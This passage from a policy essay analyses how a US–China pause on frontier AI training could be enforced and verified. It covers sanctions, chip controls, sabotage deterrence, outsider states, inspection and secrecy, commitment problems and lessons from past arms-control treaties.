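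| Stop chip sales | As the cheat needs new chips | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Switch off chips remotely | At once, if the technology worked | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Covert sabotage | Perhaps weeks, but the delay may be short | Yes | Moderate |
| Bomb data centers | At once, at known sites | Hardly | Extreme |

Resuming development is the most natural response to cheating. In Gan's example, the threat to do so is believable because a country gets 1.0 from racing late and only 0.6 from waiting while its rival races. But the threat becomes less believable the more dangerous a government thinks AI is. If a race would probably kill everyone, the cheat knows it would make no sense for its rival to join in as punishment.

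The game uses fairly mild risks, but in Gan's full simulation an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With those risks, the leader wouldn't restart during the first 6.1 months even if it caught a rival cheating, so inspections couldn't deter cheating. After that, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to restart to work, but cooperation could hold only until month 10.4. Evidence of danger that frightened governments into a pause could therefore weaken the threat meant to keep them in it.

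Sanctions don't have this problem, but they are slow. MIRI cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Sanctions between the United States and China would be expensive for both, and a government that expected to control superintelligence within a year would hardly worry about lost exports. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that, without better means of enforcement, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That may be enough to deter a small violation, but probably not a breakout that could decide the contest.

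Stopping chip sales is a stronger threat because so few companies make the chips. Choussat and Khoja propose using export controls, or sabotaging key suppliers, if either country refuses or later expels inspectors. This would hurt a project that needed to expand, but one that already had the chips it needed could finish before the shortage mattered. The threat is also weaker against China, since the United States already restricts chip sales and Huawei makes its own.

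A remote switch would be faster and would kill nobody, so it would be the best response on the list if it worked. Finke describes proposals in which members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI data centers, so any member could halt the machines by withholding its key. But a superpower might extract the keys, and hidden chips probably wouldn't have the switch. Few governments would give a rival the power to shut down their data centers, and Putin has expressed fear of exactly this.

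### Threatening sabotage

Some strategists would rely on sabotage even without an agreement. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that any superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it produce a decisive advantage. They called this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

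The attacks would start small. A government might secretly corrupt a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. Under the plan, the two countries would explain these steps to each other in advance and put data centers far from cities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) presents the plan as a way to reduce the danger of an impulse that states would have anyway.

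If it worked, both countries would slow down without having to trust each other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count this as an advantage over racing, but warn that sabotage could escalate into war.

Critics doubt that anyone could say when to attack. Hendrycks suggested a trigger of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, and expected that stage to last for months. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that the stage might end too quickly, and that companies approach it gradually, so no single day would clearly justify an attack. This objection has become stronger. METR estimated in November that AI was already responsible for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and nobody has treated that as a reason for sabotage.

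A foreign government would also struggle to detect the AI work that is supposed to trigger an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the deterrence plan understates this difficulty. The threat of attack is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

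Sabotage may not stop a project. A company that discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably destroyed only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the two sides regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Slowing a project might still be useful under an agreement, because a delay of two months could give the other side enough time to restart its own. It is much less useful if sabotage is the only means of keeping a government from building superintelligence.

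If sabotage only delays a project, the attacker has to threaten something worse, such as strikes on other targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the pressure to make worse threats to grow as companies protect their projects better, until missiles are the only threat left. Leaving projects open to sabotage also conflicts with good security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level of security.

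Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would also be worried enough to use force. I find this plausible against a weak state, but not between the United States and China, because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A president who bombed a Chinese data center would risk nuclear war to prevent a disaster that might never happen. Covert sabotage is believable, since states already do it, but it works only if the attacker can find the project. A government that hid its chips well enough to fool inspectors might hide them from saboteurs too.

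MIRI would rather set the threshold earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. These activities are easier to detect than automated research, and a response could start with a year or more left to work. But governments would have to act against projects that weren't yet dangerous, which their voters might find hard to accept.

### States outside the agreement

A country that never signed can build frontier AI without violating the agreement, and its progress could give members a reason to quit. The United States quit a treaty for a similar reason in 2002, when it left its 1972 agreement with Moscow on missile defenses. President George W. Bush said the treaty stopped the country from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states.

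How soon an outsider could catch up depends on its chips and on how fast methods improve. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s, wants to match the training of Grok 4, and waits for better methods until the best moment to start:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Shortest time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 to 4.8 years |
| Twofold | 2.6 to 3.2 years |
| Threefold | 2.0 to 2.4 years |
| Tenfold | 1.3 to 1.5 years |

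These rough calculations allow for realistic training speeds and assume that the outsider learns of every improvement. At the threefold rate, they are consistent with Scher and colleagues' guess of a couple of years. Frontier models in late 2026 are well beyond Grok 4, so matching them would take longer, though an outsider could shorten that time by buying more chips or starting from an open Chinese model. Building superintelligence would take longer still, and Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much longer.

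A rich outsider could start a frontier project much sooner if members kept selling it chips. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data center so far was built in about four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a site using a gigawatt of power is 12 months. Once the outsider had enough chips, it could therefore start a frontier project in less than a year. Denying it the chips matters more than anything members could do after it had built the data center.

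MIRI's proposal would also forbid members' companies to rent computing power to a country outside the agreement, ban imports of that country's AI services, and make it a crime for members' researchers to help it from abroad. A country that joined would get access to members' computers for approved uses and help with the cost of inspections. Joining looks like a good deal for most countries, because they couldn't make advanced chips if the United States, China and their allies all refused to help, and few could afford to lose trade with both the United States and China.

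MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to compensate. That claim was safer at a threefold rate than it is at a tenfold one. Barnett adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile them. Long public negotiations would give those governments warning and time to do so, so the two founders should restrict chip sales before they finish the treaty.

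If an outsider got close anyway, members would want a quick way out. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, compared with twelve in MIRI's draft. But shorter notice also makes it easier for a member to leave and race, and the United States and China have much more to fear from each other than from anyone else. A better rule would keep the long notice and let the two countries raise the training limit together if inspectors from both agreed that an outsider was close. They would stay ahead of the outsider, but they would have to restart part of the research they had agreed to stop.

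## Whether inspection can make up for distrust

Supporters of an agreement often say that the United States and China wouldn't have to trust each other. The Center for American Progress thinks mutual self-interest would be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes in China Daily (2026) that reducing AI's risks doesn't require broad trust.

Inspection can largely make up for distrust about what a rival is doing today, because good inspectors can check that. But a government that admits a rival's inspectors also has to believe that the rival won't exploit what they learn, and that it will still want the agreement in five or ten years. More inspection gives the rival more to exploit and does little to assure the government that the rival will still want the agreement.

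### Why governments refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming costs so much, because inspectors who check for cheating may also learn how to attack a base or how weak an army is. If inspection revealed only whether a country was cheating, two rivals in their model would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because each could remove the other's fear of cheating by letting inspectors look anywhere.

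Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting country would gain by breaking the deal and using what it had learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Suppose a country gains 60 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance that they catch it, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 40 ≥ (1 − p) × 60

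so p has to be at least 60 percent. Suppose also that the deal is worth 20 to the inspecting country, which would break it to exploit secrets worth more than that. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of the secrets exposed | Does it deter cheating? | Is it safe to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 0 | No | Yes |
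| Visits to data centers | 65% | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors inside companies | 90% | 40 | Yes | No |

Visits to data centers would make a deal possible here. If the visits exposed secrets worth 25, nothing on the list would.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons also handled his security. He had reason to fear inspections because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to let inspectors into a laboratory, American officials could likewise wrongly conclude that it was hiding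 prohibited AI research.

American and Soviet negotiators avoided this problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first demanded inspections of any missile site at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors near its own stealth technology and radar. It later proposed monitoring a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. An AI agreement would need equally narrow inspections.

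### What inspectors would learn at an AI company

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Nuclear fuel is hard to classify as military or civilian, but it has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's army. AI is also hard to classify, but it is widely used, which puts it in what the paper calls a "dead zone" for arms control. Anti-satellite weapons are in the same zone, and Washington and Moscow tried and failed to ban them three times between 1978 and 1989.

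The difficulty of telling military from civilian AI matters less for a pause than for a ban on military AI. A limit on training size would cover every large run, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when governments couldn't find a way to limit armies and air forces. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a limit on military ones, but it might have done too much damage to their economies. A pause on frontier AI would do less, because companies could keep using their existing models.

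A more serious problem is that inspections could expose secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that inspectors checking a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, which data centers support national security work, and how a laboratory organizes its research. Inspectors who could read a company's records would learn much more, including which methods failed. Inspections wouldn't require copying a model's weights, but anyone with regular access to the building could help a spy steal them. If the company also worked for the army, its records might show what the army was building.

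Inspection could expose American companies' methods, which are better than those of Chinese companies. The Chinese government hides more about its economy and politics, so it would have more to fear from foreign inspectors who could question engineers and read their messages.

Better technology might not solve this. Daley warns that AI can draw conclusions from data that looks harmless. It could, for example, use months of chip-use records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the records and analyze them later with a stronger model. A government that feared this would hand over less, its rival would become more suspicious and ask for more, and the cycle could repeat. Daley wants systems that reveal only whether a country is complying and that let the inspected country check what was released. Researchers have measured leaks of this kind of information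 in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could withstand a determined state.

Another solution is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether each side is complying. But the UN teams in Iraq were meant to be neutral too. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to find neutral staff, because most people who understand frontier models work for American or Chinese companies.

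### If the secrets already leak

Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals already steal many of these secrets. This is a good reply, though a limited one, because only information that rivals don't already have counts. If Chinese spies can already read an American company's messages, a Chinese inspector who reads them too does little extra harm.

But a spy usually gets fragments and can't ask an engineer to explain them, as an inspector can. A company can also improve its security against spies, but it would have to keep admitting inspectors for as long as the agreement lasted.

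Gan's model of a pause includes the cost of monitoring but not the harm from lost secrets, which could be large. In his simplified formula, which ignores growth in the follower's own computing power, a country six months behind needs about 15 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If inspections doubled the speed at which it learned from the leader, it would need about 10. Inspections could thus shorten the time they were meant to protect by a third. The doubling is an assumption, but it doesn't seem far-fetched if inspectors could read every experiment.

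The reply is strongest for facts such as the locations of large data centers, which a rival can often learn from satellites and spies anyway, and weakest for research methods. This is another reason to think two rivals could accept a limit on large training runs more easily than a ban on research.

### Promises about the future

Inspectors can report that a country has kept its promises, but not that it will continue to keep them, which political scientists call a commitment problem. A country might sign while it is behind and leave once it has enough chips to win, or a new leader might disagree with the old one about the danger.

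In the earlier example of two racing countries, a government keeps an agreement only if it estimates the harm from a catastrophe at more than 100. A president who estimated it at 130 could sign in good faith, and a successor who estimated it at 80 would leave. Both could be honest, and every inspection before the country left would show full compliance.

A long pause would have to survive several such changes. Plan A runs from 2029 to 2040, a period that includes at least the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. It might also have to outlast Xi, who is 73.

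Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that a country's reputation changes slowly and that good intentions can turn bad. He recommends rewards that continue only while the other side behaves well. An AI agreement could do this by releasing monitored chips every few months instead of all at once.

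Political change can also make agreements possible. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that doubt about a rival can help. A government certain that its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If it becomes unsure, an agreement with strict inspections is worth trying. Three months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. A new leader in Washington or Beijing might create a similar opening, but the other side would have little confidence that the leader's successor would keep the deal.

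### How earlier treaties ended

The worst case of cheating involved a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that bans germ weapons and then secretly built a weapons program with tens of thousands of workers, many of them at a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

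A ban on AI research that relied on each government's word would deserve very little confidence. But the Soviet case doesn't prove that inspections would have worked, because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. AI research has a similar problem, since dangerous and harmless work use the same equipment and often the same people.

The INF Treaty did much better. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, with inspectors watching. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the two sides had agreed to phase out inspections to limit what each could learn about the other's forces, and the last took place in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement shouldn't let its inspections expire before its limits do, and it would need a much faster response. The United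 States took five years to withdraw after publicly accusing Russia, while the response window in Gan's example of a Chinese breakout is less than nine months.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lost its inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. Visits stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would still respect the limits on warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026.

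A crisis over Taiwan could end AI inspections in the same way. In a few months without inspectors, neither country could build many more nuclear missiles, but a company could finish training a frontier model. An agreement on AI should therefore treat expelling inspectors almost as seriously as a forbidden training run.

The American record is also a problem. Besides the INF Treaty and its 1972 agreement with Moscow on missile defenses, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, in 2020. The Iran case most weakens the idea that inspection can replace trust. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's main limits, but a new president left because he thought the terms were bad.

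Senate ratification would give China limited protection, since presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking the Senate. China and the United States would each have more reason to sign if they expected to be reasonably safe even on the day the other withdrew.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that has long criticized arms control, says American officials tend to overlook violations to protect the negotiations. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did nothing effective to stop. This is a strong argument against relying on detection alone, and it supports agreeing on the penalties before anyone cheats.

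But a treaty can be useful even if it eventually ends. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a warning to Americans who want to negotiate over AI. Coe and Vaynman point out that this treaty and its successor held back spending on large warships for more than a decade. An AI pause that lasted that long would be a success if researchers used the time well.

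### What each side holds against the other

China's main grievance is about chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under license is the H200, which Bessent treated as second-tier in an interview in AsiaOne. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

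Even the permitted sales have caused distrust. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes American rules that require the chips to pass through the United States for testing and give the US government a share of the revenue. China worries that somebody could tamper with them on the way. By May, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. In November Bessent said orders were still scarce because China wanted to build its own chips.

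The proposed treaties, MIRI's draft and Plan A, would both reward China with monitored chips. If Beijing fears what Americans might do to a chip during a test, it will be even more nervous about a chip with built-in monitoring. Before accepting one, China would at least need its own engineers to help design the monitoring and to inspect the chips.

Many Chinese commentators see talk of a slowdown as part of the same campaign. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay, which also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, "further proof" that America wants technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The telecom expert Ma Jihua, quoted in the state-run Global Times, said that no company will slow down and that each wants only the others to (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

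The Chinese critics are right that Amodei's terms would keep China behind. Ma's prediction was too sweeping, since two months later Anthropic delayed its next training run, though only by about six weeks. And if China treats both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as containment, nothing an American says can change its mind, though American actions might. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent from June 2025 to April 2026, and the harder task is persuading officials that safety isn't another name for holding China back.

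Americans have their own complaints. Earlier this year, the White House accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Fudan University. Chip smuggling is another complaint. Dodge and Hochberg also accuse China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. In the 2020 trade deal, for example, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It fell far short, although the pandemic disrupted trade.

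These complaints are serious, but some are better evidence than others of whether China would keep a treaty. Copying a model usually breaks a company's terms of service, and smuggling breaks American export law. Neither breaks a promise by the Chinese government, though Beijing could probably have done more to stop both. The trade deal is better evidence, because the government itself made that promise.

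Dodge and Hochberg think a treaty would bind only the United States, where courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. Inspectors in China would reduce this imbalance, but only if Washington were willing to act on their reports. Dodge and Hochberg also say China wants to slow everyone else down because it is behind, while Ma says America wants to do so because it is ahead. A pause can't put each country at a disadvantage to the other. Who gains would depend on the terms, which negotiators can change.

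### Restricting chips while asking for a pause

IFP recommends both tighter chip controls and research on verifying an agreement, but Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quotes the view that America needs either an enforceable treaty or a campaign to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI.

The Cold War suggests that a country can restrict a rival's access to technology and still reach arms agreements with it. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc, and Moscow still signed several arms treaties. But the Soviet Union could build its own missiles and had roughly caught up with America in nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China hasn't caught up in chips, so chip controls directly affect the AI race that a pause would freeze.

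Chip controls could help bring about a pause. They give the United States something valuable to offer, and they lengthen the time China would need to catch up if it cheated. They would help most if Washington stated what China would have to do to get them lifted. Without such a statement, China has good reason to expect the controls to continue after it signs, and to build a separate supply of chips that inspectors would find harder to track.

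Lifting the controls first would be a mistake, because more chips would make a breakout faster. A better offer would be to freeze the controls while the two sides negotiate, then release chips in small batches to data centers that both countries inspect. The November restrictions went in the opposite direction. Xi still met Trump that week and reportedly made his promise about military AI, but neither step required much of China, so they don't show that Beijing would accept a pause on the same terms.

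MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls out of the AI talks. This makes sense for the modest exchange of safety practices they propose, but it wouldn't work for a pause, because nobody can negotiate a limit on computing power without discussing chips.

### Steps that would build a record

Small agreements could help each government learn whether the others keep their word, but only if a dishonest government would be less likely to keep them than an honest one. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China would honor a pause. If an honest China would keep an easy promise 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one 90 percent, seeing China keep it raises Washington's estimate only to 51 percent. If the promise were harder, so that a dishonest China would keep it only 40 percent of the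 time and an honest one still 95 percent, the estimate would rise to 70 percent. Seeing China keep a second, independent promise with the same odds would raise it to 85 percent.

Most of the steps so far are promises that are easy to make. Unofficial talks between scientists are valuable, but scientists can't commit their governments. China Focus describes five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, including one in Beijing where American and Chinese researchers agreed on red lines such as AI that copies itself without permission. AMC Insights (2026) suggests that lighter measures from arms control, such as agreed triggers and monitoring requirements, would transfer to AI more easily than intrusive inspections. They probably would, but they would also reveal less about whether a government could be trusted to keep to a pause.

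Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments limit what countries do with AI instead of what they build. Such a rule is easier to check, but the other side can respond only after the damage is done. They also propose, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that leading states and companies make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. This could make later inspections less threatening because inspectors could stay out of military sites, but those sites would have to be too small to matter.

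Three harder steps would reveal more:

1. Each government reports an AI incident that its rival didn't already know about. Scher and Thiergart think shared reporting can build trust without exposing very sensitive information. The new incident channel could carry the reports.
2. Each opens one data center to a joint test of monitoring equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) expects that methods for confirming how much computing a training run used would do little to advance AI itself, though inspectors might learn about a site's security.
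3. Each stops large training runs at a few named sites for three months and lets the other's inspectors confirm it.

The second step has a good precedent. In 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. In 1990 the governments agreed on how to check compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had signed but never ratified. Daley cites another group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests before governments agreed to a complete ban. AI is moving too fast for two decades of preparation, so the first joint test should begin before the two governments decide whether they want a pause.

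The third step is the most informative because both countries would give up some progress. Either could still cheat elsewhere, so the trial wouldn't prove that a national pause would hold. But the companies would learn what inspectors wanted to see, and the governments would learn whether their secrets had stayed safe. A government that refused even a three-month trial at a few sites would be unlikely to accept a pause lasting years.
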